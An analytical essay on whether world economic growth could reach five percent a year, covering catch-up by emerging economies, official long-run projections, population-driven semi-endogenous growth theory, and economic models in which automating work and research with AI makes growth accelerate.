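About two-thirds of South Korea's growth in output per person between 1962 and 1991 came from catching up with the United States. On Maddison's figures, its output per person rose from about a tenth of the American level to about 40 percent. It grew by 6.9 percent a year, while American output per person grew by about 2.2 percent. The difference of 4.7 points came from closing the gap, which shrank by about 3 percent a year in logarithmic terms. South Korean firms could license foreign designs, buy foreign machines and hire foreign engineers. They would have had less to borrow if the American economy had not grown. The world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so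 once the gaps between countries have closed, its output per person can grow only as fast as the frontier's.

Export-led growth has a similar limit. Japan, South Korea and China each took a rising share of world markets, and not all countries can do that at once. This limit is less strict than the one on borrowing technology, since trade among poor countries can grow too.

The economist Paul Krugman, quoted by Patel and his co-authors, argues that each country that starts to catch up can grow faster than the last because it has more methods to copy. Japan after the war grew faster than the countries that had caught up with Britain in the nineteenth century, and he thinks South Korea and then China grew faster still. Pritchett and Summers's figures support this only in part. China's fastest spell (8.6 percent) was slower than Japan's (9.0 percent), but China kept growing quickly for three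 times as long.

Singapore comes closest to being a country that grew quickly at the frontier. Its output per person rose by about 4.2 percent a year from 1980 to 2010, and by 2010 it was higher than America's at PPP. But Singapore is a single city with a port and many foreign multinationals, and it too relied on technology that firms had developed elsewhere. The United States has had to develop much more of its own technology, and its output per person grew by only 2.5 percent a year even in the postwar boom.

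## How much catch-up can add to world growth

Emerging and developing economies have 86 percent of the world's people, and most of these countries can still copy plenty from the most productive economies. But their catch-up raises world growth in proportion to their share of world output, which is much smaller than their share of population.

### Growth as a weighted sum

World growth at PPP is the average of the two groups' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output:

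world growth = s × emerging growth + (1 − s) × advanced growth

The IMF puts the advanced share for 2025 at 39.4 percent. Its table gives 60.1 percent for the emerging group, but the regions in that group add up to 60.6, which also brings the total to 100, so 60.1 is probably a misprint. For 2026 the IMF forecasts growth of 2.1 percent in advanced economies and 3.7 percent in emerging ones, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC:

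0.394 × 2.1 + 0.606 × 3.7 = 3.1

If advanced economies kept growing by 2.1 percent a year, emerging economies would have to grow by 6.9 percent for the world to reach five percent. India grows at about that rate, so the average emerging economy would have to grow as fast as India does.

India already grows at the required pace, but China is slowing, so the other emerging economies would have to grow faster than that. SteelOrbis gives the IMF's 2026 forecasts as 4.5 percent for China and 7 percent for India in its fiscal year. At those rates, the two countries would add about 1.5 percentage points to world growth. The other emerging economies, which produce a third of world output, would need to grow by 8.3 percent, but the forecasts imply about 2.4 percent.

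They look worse than usual this year because the war in the Middle East has pushed several of them into deep recession. Business Standard reports that the IMF expects Iraq's economy to shrink by 16 percent and Qatar's by 15.6 percent. But the same countries grew by only about 3.3 percent in 2025.

World growth of five percent is slightly easier to reach over a full decade, because emerging economies' share of output rises as they outgrow advanced ones, which gives their growth more weight. If advanced economies grew 2.1 percent a year, constant growth of 6.6 percent in emerging economies would be enough for a ten-year average of five percent.

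The emerging group came very close to that rate from 2003 to 2012, when it grew by about 6.5 percent a year. World growth passed five percent in four of those years but averaged only about 4 percent, because the emerging group was then a smaller part of the world economy and advanced economies grew slowly after the 2008 financial crisis. The same growth in the emerging group today would bring the world close to the target. But China grew by more than 10 percent a year in that decade, and the rest of the group by only about 5 percent. With China growing at 4 percent, the rest would have to grow by nearly 8 percent for the group to reach 6.5 percent again.

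The table shows how the room for catch-up varies by region. The first two columns come from the IMF's appendix, and the third is calculated from them. All figures are percentages for 2025.

| Region | Share of world output | Share of world population | Income per person relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 39.4 | 13.9 | 100 |
| Emerging Europe | 7.6 | 4.4 | 61 |
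| China | 19.6 | 17.5 | 40 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7.1 | 8.1 | 31 |
| Middle East and Central Asia | 7.5 | 11.3 | 23 |
| Other emerging Asia | 7.0 | 11.7 | 21 |
| India | 8.2 | 18.2 | 16 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3.6 | 14.9 | 9 |

The poorest regions have the most room to catch up, but faster growth there adds little to world growth because they produce so little. Sub-Saharan Africa has more people than the advanced economies but produces 3.6 percent of world output. If its growth rose by five percentage points, which would be an extraordinary success for Africans, world growth would rise by less than 0.2 points.

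### A world of two blocs

The weighted sum gives the growth that emerging economies need, but not how fast they must catch up. For that, suppose that the world consists of two blocs. The richer one is at the technological frontier, and its output per person grows by 1.5 percent a year. The poorer one has a quarter of its income, which is the actual ratio between emerging and advanced economies. Population grows by 0.2 percent a year in the richer bloc and 1.0 percent in the poorer one. If β is the convergence rate:

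growth per person in the poorer bloc = 1.5 + β × ln(frontier income / own income)

With a fourfold gap in output per person and a convergence rate of 2 percent a year, output per person in the poorer bloc grows 2.8 percentage points faster than at the frontier (0.02 times 1.386, the natural logarithm of four), or 4.3 percent a year. Total output grows by 5.3 percent a year in the poorer bloc and 1.7 percent in the richer bloc. With the IMF's weights, the world economy grows by 3.9 percent a year.

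Without any catch-up, the world would grow by 2.2 percent a year. Convergence at 2 percent a year adds 1.7 points, bringing growth to about 3.9 percent. Growth of five percent requires a convergence rate of 3.35 percent.

The next table follows world growth over time, in percent a year, at five convergence rates.

| Convergence rate | What the rate corresponds to | At the start | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
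|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no catch-up | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | the average poor country, 2000–2019 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.3 | the emerging group in 2025 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | American states | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 3.35 | the rate needed for five percent | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

The third row is the closest to the present. In 2025, growth per person was 1.8 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, which closed 1.3 percent of the logarithmic gap between them. At that rate, the example gives world growth of 3.3 percent, close to the actual figure. The 1.3 percent rate is higher than the 0.4 percent for the average poor country because China and India account for so much of the group's output.

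At a convergence rate of 2 percent, the poorer bloc's advantage in growth per person falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 after 30 years. But its share of world output rises from 61 to 79 percent, which offsets part of the resulting slowdown in world growth. World growth after 30 years is 3.5 percent, compared with 3.1 percent if the share had stayed the same.

The boost from faster convergence also fades sooner. With convergence at 3.35 percent a year, world growth starts at five percent but falls to 3.8 percent after 30 years. After 50 years it is slightly lower than it would have been with convergence at 2 percent, because the bloc has caught up earlier and has little left to copy. Since growth starts to fall at once, a convergence rate of 3.35 percent would not pass the ten-year test, which requires about 3.6 percent.

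Even South Korea, during its fast decades, closed only about 3 percent of its income gap with rich countries each year, and few countries have done better for that long. So five percent world growth through catch-up alone would require emerging economies as a whole, where six in every seven people live, to close the gap faster than South Korea did.

Treating the world as two blocs is crude, and splitting the emerging bloc into the seven regions in the earlier table makes five percent growth harder to reach. If each region converges at 2 percent a year, catch-up adds 1.5 percentage points to world growth instead of 1.7, because much of the emerging group's output comes from China and emerging Europe, which are closer to the frontier and have less to gain. The convergence rate needed for five percent growth rises to about 3.7 percent a year.

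The total gain from catch-up is also limited, however fast it happens. If every emerging economy reached the average income of advanced economies, with today's populations, world output would be 0.394 + 0.606 × 4, or about 2.8 times its present level. This very large gain can happen only once. If the frontier grew as in the example, holding world growth at five percent would use up the gain in less than 40 years.

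Faster growth at the frontier would lift both blocs. If frontier output per person grew by 2.5 percent a year instead of 1.5, and the poorer bloc kept converging at the classic rate of 2 percent a year, world growth would start at 4.9 percent. The extra point at the frontier would therefore add almost as much as convergence at a speed no large group of countries has ever reached.

### An ageing rich world and a young Africa

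The example holds population growth constant, but the rate is falling. The UN (2024) projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Ten years earlier, its projection for 2100 was 700 million higher. One person in four already lives in a country whose population has peaked.

StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which draws on the UN's projections, puts population growth at 0.83 percent in 2026 and 0.5 percent by 2046. Total growth of five percent requires 4.1 percent growth per person today and would require 4.5 percent by 2046. Slower population growth would also lower every figure in the table above by roughly a third of a percentage point by then.

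The slowdown in population growth is very uneven. China is likely to lose about 200 million people by the mid-2050s, while the population of sub-Saharan Africa rises by about four fifths, to some 2.2 billion. Africa's population growth of around 2.5 percent a year accounts for nearly half of the world's increase in people, but it adds only about 0.09 percentage points to world output growth because African incomes are so low. As a growing share of the world's people live in the poorest region, average income in the emerging group rises more slowly than incomes in its individual countries.

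Growth depends on the age of the population as well as its size. Guillemette (2025) estimates in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* that the growing number of people aged 15 to 74 now adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to world growth, but that this contribution will shrink steadily and turn negative in the early 2080s. Between now and 2050, a falling share of working-age people takes 0.7 points a year off growth in output per person in South Korea, while a rising share adds 0.5 points in sub-Saharan Africa.

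A young population helps only if the extra workers find productive jobs. Africa has recently grown slowly for such a poor region, and in Guillemette's projection this weakness cancels almost all the growth it would get from catch-up before 2050. In India, more women are taking paid work, and rising employment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, though this too can happen only once.

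### Long-run projections without an AI break

Guillemette's long-run scenarios for the OECD are the most detailed official ones. They cover 139 countries individually and 55 more in three regional groups. Potential growth is the rate an economy can keep up when it uses its workers and machines at normal capacity. In the main scenario, world potential growth falls from 2.9 percent a year now to 2.7 percent in the early 2030s, 2.1 percent in the early 2040s and about 1.3 percent late in the century.

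Most of the growth comes from labour efficiency, the part of output per worker that capital does not explain. For each country, Guillemette adds up several parts:

labour efficiency growth = frontier progress + catch-up + momentum − climate damage

Frontier progress is 1 percent a year in every country, close to what large advanced economies have averaged over the past 30 years. The catch-up term is the gap with the United States multiplied by a convergence speed, which Guillemette estimates from data for 1996 to 2023. The speed depends on the rule of law, openness to the world economy and stable inflation, and ranges from zero to 2.6 percent a year. It is about 2 percent for large advanced economies, 1.1 percent for large emerging ones and 0.7 percent for sub-Saharan Africa. Momentum is the part of a country's recent growth that the other terms do not explain, and half of it disappears every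 six years.

Up to 2050, catch-up adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in world labour efficiency, while climate damage subtracts 0.1 points and momentum subtracts 0.2. With frontier progress included, labour efficiency grows 1.3 percent a year. Catch-up adds far less than the 1.7 points in the two-bloc example, mainly because the poorest countries score badly on the conditions that determine how fast they converge. China accounts for almost a third of world growth today and none by the late 2050s. Living standards in the typical OECD country rise only from 66 percent of the American level in 2025 to 73 percent in 2050.

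Guillemette describes the scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and assumes that countries never improve the conditions that govern catch-up. Better policy could raise growth. If large emerging economies converged at 2 percent a year instead of 1.1, world growth would be roughly half a percentage point higher. Raising frontier progress to 1.5 percent, the value OECD economists used before 2019, would add another half point. Together, the two changes would lift world growth in the early 2030s from 2.7 to about 3.7 percent.

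Other official projections are similar. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* projects growth in 2031 of 1.5 percent for advanced economies and 2.4 percent for the world at market exchange rates, which is a little under 3 percent at PPP. In *Falling Long-Term Growth Prospects* (2023), the World Bank estimated world potential growth of 2.2 percent a year for 2022–30, down from 2.6 percent in 2011–21 and 3.5 percent in the decade before. These figures also use market exchange rates, and 2.2 percent corresponds to about 2.7 percent at PPP. The Bank calculated that a push to raise investment, trade and employment in every country could add at most 0.7 percentage points.

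Academic projections cover longer periods and emphasize uncertainty more. For *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus surveyed economists. The median estimate for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Adding population growth of about 0.4 percent a year gives total growth of about 2.5 percent.

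The next table puts the projections on the same basis. The last column is approximate.

| Projection | Period | Published figure (percent a year) | Total growth at PPP (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank | 2022–2030 | 2.2, market exchange rates | 2.7 |
| IMF | 2031 | 2.4, market exchange rates | 2.9 |
| Guillemette | early 2030s | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Guillemette | early 2040s | 2.1 | 2.1 |
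| Christensen and colleagues | 2010–2100 | 2.1, per person | 2.5 |

The highest official forecast is 2.9 percent. The forecasters use similar data and assume that productivity in the leading economies will keep growing at about its recent pace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

If the economists' uncertainty followed a normal distribution, the survey's wide range would imply a 1 to 2 percent chance that output per person grows by more than 4.5 percent a year until 2100, enough for total output to grow by about five percent a year. Growth could exceed five percent more easily in a single decade than over the whole century, since a fast decade can come between ordinary ones.

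Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson (2022) used a purely statistical model in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* to project incomes over the next hundred years from data on 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. The model splits each country's income into a trend shared with other countries and a gap of its own, which closes at a speed that differs between countries. In some countries the gap closes so slowly that a century of data might show no convergence. Even with such a long record, the range of possible growth paths they found was very wide.

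## Why frontier growth depends on population

One of the main theories of growth implies that productivity at the frontier will eventually grow more slowly than official forecasters assume. In this theory, frontier productivity rises because people find new ideas, so its growth depends on how fast the number of people looking for ideas increases.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so economists call ideas non-rival. Kremer's model uses this property, and in 1990 the American economist Paul Romer showed how important it is. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) gives the example of a spreadsheet program, which programmers have to write only once even if a million workers use it, whereas each worker needs a separate computer.

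A simple equation for output shows why this matters:

Y = A × L

Y is output, L is the number of workers and A is the stock of ideas. A firm can double its output by building a second, identical factory and hiring as many workers again, without having to invent its product a second time. Doubling L therefore doubles Y. Doubling both L and A quadruples Y, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

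Output per worker, Y/L, equals A, so it depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per worker. A country with twice as many workers needs twice as many machines to be equally rich, but it can use the same ideas.

### From researchers to growth

The next step is an equation for how people produce ideas:

dA/dt = R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, which for now can mean the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate one another's work, for example when two teams race to the same discovery. The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects new research. It is above zero if past discoveries help researchers, as the microscope did, and below zero if people made the easy discoveries first and left the hard ones.

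Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below one, the bottom of this fraction rises as knowledge accumulates. Growth can stay constant only if the top rises equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth of R, and the bottom at (1−φ) times the growth of A. Setting the two equal gives:

growth of A = r × growth of R, where r = λ / (1−φ)

The number r is the returns to research, the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by one percent.

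Suppose r is one third, as it is when λ is 1 and φ is −2. If research effort grows by 3 percent a year, productivity then grows by 1 percent a year. A single doubling of research effort eventually raises productivity by 26 percent (2 to the power of one third) and adds nothing after that. If effort stopped growing, productivity growth would fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent after 33 years and 0.25 percent after a century.

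The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher. Long-run productivity growth therefore equals r times population growth. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. In Kremer's account of the distant past, too, more people produce more ideas.

Jones thinks better researchers cannot take the place of more researchers. Twenty years of schooling make a researcher more productive by a fixed amount, and the next generation gains only that amount from its own twenty years. For researcher quality to grow without limit, children would have to learn twice as much per hour if their parents knew twice as much, and there is essentially no evidence that they do.

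The theory applies to the world, or at least to the group of countries that produce new ideas, but not to a single country, because each country also uses ideas from abroad.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. They mostly calculated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay for scientists does not count as more research. If a fixed amount of research always produced the same growth rate, research productivity would stay constant.

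Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971, a growth rate of 35 percent a year. Keeping up that rate took more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.7 percent a year. Dividing 6.7 by 35 gives 0.19, so each 1 percent improvement in chips made the next one about 0.2 percent harder to achieve. If λ is 1, then 1−φ is 0.19 and r is 1/0.19.

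"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares growth in the yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat with spending on crop research. For cancer and heart disease, it compares the years of life saved with the number of clinical trials and scientific papers. For the whole American economy, it compares TFP growth with total research effort. Research effort has risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has been flat or falling.

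| Field | How much harder each 1 percent gain makes the next (percent) | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| United States economy | about 3 | about 0.33 |
| Maize and soybeans | 6 to 7 | about 0.15 |

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a slightly more exact figure of 0.32 for the whole economy, also from Bloom et al. Boeing and Hünermund (2020) repeated the firm-level part of Bloom et al.'s study with three decades of data from China and Germany and found a similar decline.

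A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as normal. It points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so doubling their density again means going from 32 million to 64 million times the original. The commentary finds it unsurprising that this takes far more people than the first doubling did, and considers "harder" the wrong word for it.

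This is a good objection for chips, where φ is about 0.8. Past discoveries helped, and each researcher now adds far more transistors per chip than a researcher did in 1971. The objection fails for the economy as a whole, where φ is about −2. Research effort rose more than twentyfold while the level of productivity rose only a few times over, so even an equal absolute gain now takes more research than before. The choice of word doesn't change r, which depends only on how productivity responds to research effort.

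Measuring research effort is a more serious problem. Official figures mostly cover formal research in manufacturing, which employs less than a tenth of American workers, and miss much of the work that goes into starting a new kind of business. It is also unclear how much Chinese or German research to count towards American growth. If true effort has grown half as fast as measured effort, r is about two thirds instead of one third.

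TFP is also an imperfect measure of ideas. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although neither country lost technical knowledge. Jones attributes the fall to misallocation, with labour and capital increasingly in the wrong firms. The estimate of one third for r is therefore rough, but r would have to be several times larger to change what the theory implies for five percent growth.

### Where American growth came from

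If population growth is the only lasting source of growth and r is one third, US population growth of about 1 percent a year would support growth of only 0.3 percent a year in output per person. Actual growth since 1950 has been about 2 percent. Jones attributes the difference to large but temporary sources of growth.

| Source of growth in output per person | Percentage points a year | Why it must end |
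|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | Nobody can spend a whole life in school |
| More people in paid work | 0.2 | The share in work cannot pass 100 percent |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | Gains stop once everyone is in the right job |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | The share in research cannot pass 100 percent |
| Growth of the labour force | 0.3 | Lasts as long as the population grows |
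| Total | 2.0 | |

Average schooling rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, nearly a year per decade. Each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, which gives the 0.5 points in the first row. Women's entry into paid work raised the share of Americans with jobs from about 55 to 62 percent. The 0.3 points for better use of talent come largely from a study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, and Jones calls that figure very uncertain.

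New ideas contributed about 1 point in total. He did not measure how that point was split between the rising share of researchers and the growing labour force, but assumed that r was one third. This assigns 0.3 points to a labour force growing by 1 percent a year and the rest to the rising share of researchers. If r were one half, the split would be even, and long-run growth would be 0.5 percent a year.

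The temporary sources of growth will run out at very different times. Schooling is already levelling off, as the shares of young Americans who finish high school and college have changed little since the 1990s. The share of people working in research can rise much further. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, about one person in 800, and if that share rose by 2 percent a year, it would still be below 1 percent after a century. So the theory gives a strong reason to expect growth to slow eventually, but it doesn't predict when.

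Research employment is already growing more slowly in rich countries. In the United States it grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent over the same periods. If China and Russia are included, it fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, though some Chinese research goes into catching up rather than finding new ideas.

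Billions of people have never had a realistic chance to become researchers. Jones estimates that training them in China, India and elsewhere could multiply the number of researchers by three to seven, which would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent. That would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth if spread over a century or more. Removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add up to 0.3 points in the United States, where women were less than 12 percent of inventors in 2016. These gains could offset the loss from schooling, but they would not lift growth far above 2 percent.

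### If the population shrinks

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) worked out what happens if the population falls. Fertility in high-income countries was about 1.7 children per woman in the late 2010s, below the slightly more than two needed for a stable population.

Suppose the population, and with it research effort, shrinks by 1 percent a year. All future research then adds up to a finite amount, equal to 100 years of research at today's level (1 divided by 0.01). If λ is 1 and φ is −2, A³ rises in proportion to the research done. With productivity growing by 1 percent a year at the start:

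final A³ = 1 + 3 × 0.01 × 100 = 4

Productivity therefore levels off at about 1.59 times today's level (the cube root of 4), and its growth in this example falls to about 0.3 percent a year after 50 years. Jones gets about 1.9 times with slightly different values for λ and φ. Living standards stop rising while the population keeps shrinking, an outcome he calls the "Empty Planet".

If the population instead stayed constant, growth in living standards would slow but never stop, and incomes would have no ceiling. Whether women average slightly more or slightly fewer than two children therefore matters greatly in the long run. Jones also finds that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate may be unable to restart growth even with the best policies.

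Populations may not shrink forever, though, because groups with many children become a larger share of the total over time. Even if the population falls, a rise in the share of people who work in research could outweigh the decline for many decades.

### Models in which growth need not fall

Romer's original model, like several others from the early 1990s, sets φ equal to one. This removes A from the right-hand side of the growth equation, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. Economists call such models fully endogenous. In the simplest version, tripling the number of researchers would triple growth permanently, and governments could raise world growth to five percent by paying for enough research.

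The twentieth century was close to a test of whether more research effort raises the growth rate. American research effort rose more than twentyfold, and growth did not rise. Defenders of fully endogenous growth models replied that a larger economy also has more products, so research on each product may not have increased. Bloom and colleagues ran their study partly to check this and found that research productivity also fell within individual products and firms.

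Erdil and Besiroglu think it is hard to get good evidence on which theory is right, but they cite two statistical comparisons in which semi-endogenous models better fitted data on output, productivity and research. Semi-endogenous growth is also consistent with the slowdown in growth per person after 1973, which Kremer's model could not explain. A shrinking population also limits growth in fully endogenous models. In the example above, incomes would level off at 2.7 times today's level instead of 1.6 times.

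The two theories are hard to tell apart when φ is close to one. Suppose productivity growth is temporarily 2 percent and its long-run rate is 1 percent. Growth falls halfway back to 1 percent in about 14 years with the economy-wide estimate of φ, but takes about 200 years with the estimate for chips. If the whole economy were like the chip industry, a burst of extra research could raise growth for generations, but the economy-wide estimate implies that the effect would fade much sooner.

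### The researchers that five percent would need

Five percent total growth now requires 4.1 percent growth per person. If new ideas had to supply all of that, and r is one third, research effort would have to grow by about 12 percent a year, doubling every six years. Starting from 10 million researchers, everyone on earth would have to be a researcher within about 60 years. If catch-up by poorer countries kept adding about 1.1 points, as in the two-bloc example at the 2025 pace, research effort would still have to grow by 9 percent a year, three times its recent rate.

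Passing the ten-year test would be even harder, because productivity responds slowly to research effort. If research effort grew by 6 percent a year instead of 3 percent for a decade, productivity growth over that decade would average only about 1.15 percent a year instead of 1 percent.

A sudden jump in the number of researchers would do more. If the number quadrupled overnight, the newcomers were as good as the existing researchers, and nobody duplicated anyone else's work, productivity growth would start at 4 percent, average 2.9 percent over the first decade and fall to 1.9 percent over the second. That would add 1.9 points to world growth in the first decade, just enough to lift it from 3.1 to 5 percent, provided every country used the new ideas immediately. But nobody can train 30 million researchers overnight, and if they arrived gradually over 40 years, they would add only about 0.6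 points a year.

Without a new source of researchers, such as machines that can do research, population growth determines the long-run rate of economic growth. Total growth is then population growth plus r times population growth. At the 0.5 percent population growth projected for 2046, the world economy would grow by about 0.7 percent a year once catch-up and all the temporary sources of growth had run out.

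## Models in which automation makes growth accelerate

Population growth limits long-run economic growth only as long as production and research need people. Investors can use today's output to build more factories but not more workers. If machines could do everything workers do, saving would increase the workforce as well as the number of factories, and every input would be what economists call accumulable.

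In 2021 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked whether advanced AI could push growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate. His argument revives Kremer's loop between people and ideas, except that, as *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) describes, new ideas lead to more AI systems instead of more people, and those systems produce more ideas. Davidson put the chance of growth that fast this century at about one in three, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrived in time. Later writers have mostly kept his threshold, but Erdil and Besiroglu measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count.

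### The increasing-returns condition

Suppose that machines can do all work, including research. Output is then:

Y = A × K^β

K now covers everything that people can build, including machine workers, and A is the level of technology. The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by one percent. It equals one if doubling the factories and machine workers doubles output, and it is below one if something that nobody can build, such as land, limits output.

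Now let output rise by 1 percent, and let the economy keep investing the same shares of it in machines and in research. K eventually rises by 1 percent, which adds β percent to output. Research effort also rises by 1 percent, because machines do the research and the economy can buy more of them. That adds r percent, where r is the returns to research. The first 1 percent therefore comes back as r + β percent. If

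r + β > 1

each round is larger than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. With the economy-wide estimate of 0.32 for r, β has to exceed 0.68.

In today's economy the loop fades. Capital earns about a third of income, so 1 percent more capital adds about 0.33 percent to output, the next round adds 0.11 percent, and so on. Research effort depends on the number of researchers, and higher output no longer increases the population.

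With full automation, β would probably be well above 0.68. According to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If that share stayed the same while machines replaced people, β would be about 0.95, and the condition would hold for r as low as 0.06. The uncertainty about r therefore hardly matters here, and the argument depends much more on the premise that machines can do every task at a reasonable cost.

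Erdil and Besiroglu consider the argument fairly strong because semi-endogenous models describe past growth reasonably well. They concede that anyone who thinks institutions are the deeper cause of growth should be less confident that more workers, human or not, would speed it up.

### Growth from saving alone

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new ideas at all. They hold technology constant and write output as

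Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L counts workers of either kind and K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and equipment. Savers divide their investment between K and new machine workers, each of which does the work of one average American. Once machine workers outnumber people, L and K both grow in proportion to saving, and the economy's growth rate depends on the saving rate and on the cost of a machine worker. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

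cost per worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves.

Their 2023 estimate of the cost starts from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. Computer hardware cost about a dollar a year for every 2 × 10^18 calculations, which gives $15,000 per worker. The condition then holds if s is at least 20 percent, which is within the usual range for Western countries and well below the rates that Japan, China and Singapore have reached.

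Hardware has become cheaper since 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that computing power per dollar rises by about 37 percent a year. Three years at that pace would lower the cost of a machine worker to about $5,800, and a saving rate of 10 percent would then be enough. This update is rough because it assumes chip prices have followed the trend through a boom in demand.

The amount of computing a worker needs matters more than the price of computing. The table shows growth with a 20 percent saving rate, calculated from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula without allowing for wear.

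| Computing needed per worker | Cost in 2023 | Growth (percent a year) | Rough cost in 2026 | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's best guess | $15,000 | 30 | $5,800 | 58 |
| Ten times as much | $150,000 | 6 | $58,000 | 12 |

Depreciation lowers all of these figures. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that it is far below 30 percent a year, but chips go out of date within a few years. If machines lost 15 percent of their value annually, the example with a $15,000 worker would give growth of 15 percent instead of 30. At the same rate, the machine workers in the second row would wear out faster than they could be replaced out of saving.

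A less obvious assumption is that machine workers can produce with much less equipment than people use now. On Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the United States has $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, or about $424,000 per worker. In their model, when a machine worker costs $15,000, savers spend only about $6,400 on equipment for it, and each worker produces less than a third as much as an American does now. But a machine worker in a chip plant, a mine or a hospital may need nearly as much equipment as a person does. Suppose it needed the full $424,000 and produced $150,000 a year. Saving a fifth of that would give $30,000, about 7 percent of the cost of adding another equipped worker, and replacing what wears out would use up most or all of it. Cheap machine workers therefore produce explosive growth only if they can also work with much less equipment, or make equipment much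 cheaper.

The estimate also covers only computing and electricity, so it leaves out the robot bodies that physical work would require, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays matter less, with growth falling only slightly if investment takes a few years to produce usable machines. They also describe a 2001 paper in which Hanson reached a similar conclusion. In his model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year before machines replace workers to roughly the rate at which computers improve, which was about 40 percent a year at the time.

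Their third argument is that rapid automation could raise output a great deal in a short time, even if growth slowed again afterwards. A decade of five percent growth leaves output only about 20 percent larger than a decade of 3.1 percent growth. Automation that raised world output by that much within ten years, on top of its usual growth, would pass the ten-year test without any lasting change in the growth rate.

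### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek distinguish automating production, which lets machines build more machines, from automating research, which lets machines improve machines. Discussions of AI often conflate the two.

For production, they start with the extreme case in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = A × K + B × L

A can stand for the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If the economy saves a share s of its output and a share d of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at a rate of s × A − d. If a machine can build 1.5 machines a year, the economy saves 20 percent of its output, and 10 percent of machines wear out each year, growth settles at 20 percent a year, even with no new ideas. If A also rises, growth keeps accelerating, and people's share of income falls towards zero.

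Capital alone can sustain growth if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds one, because plentiful machines can then make up for scarce people. Substitution need not be perfect. Today the elasticity is at most one, so capital alone cannot sustain growth. Trammell and Korinek's central question is whether AI will raise it above one.

They also consider land. If land earns 5 percent of income and technology improves at a rate set outside the model, land stops growth from accelerating, and long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 0.05. Progress of 1 percent a year would then support growth of 20 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent when machines earn a third of income and the number of workers is constant.

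Automating research alone does much less in a standard model. Suppose the economy can buy machine researchers with its output, but people still do the same share of production work as now. The increasing-returns sum is 0.33 for capital plus 0.32 for research, or 0.65, so growth does not explode. Population growth still determines the long-run rate. If population grows 0.5 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in total output only from about 0.7 to 1.0 percent. Output could grow much faster for a while, as many machine researchers started work at once. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it.

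They add that full automation doesn't require fast progress in AI. As long as someone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. If wages grew by 2 percent a year, a machine that costs ten times too much today would become worth buying after about 116 years at a constant price. If its price also fell by a fifth each year, it would take less than ten years.

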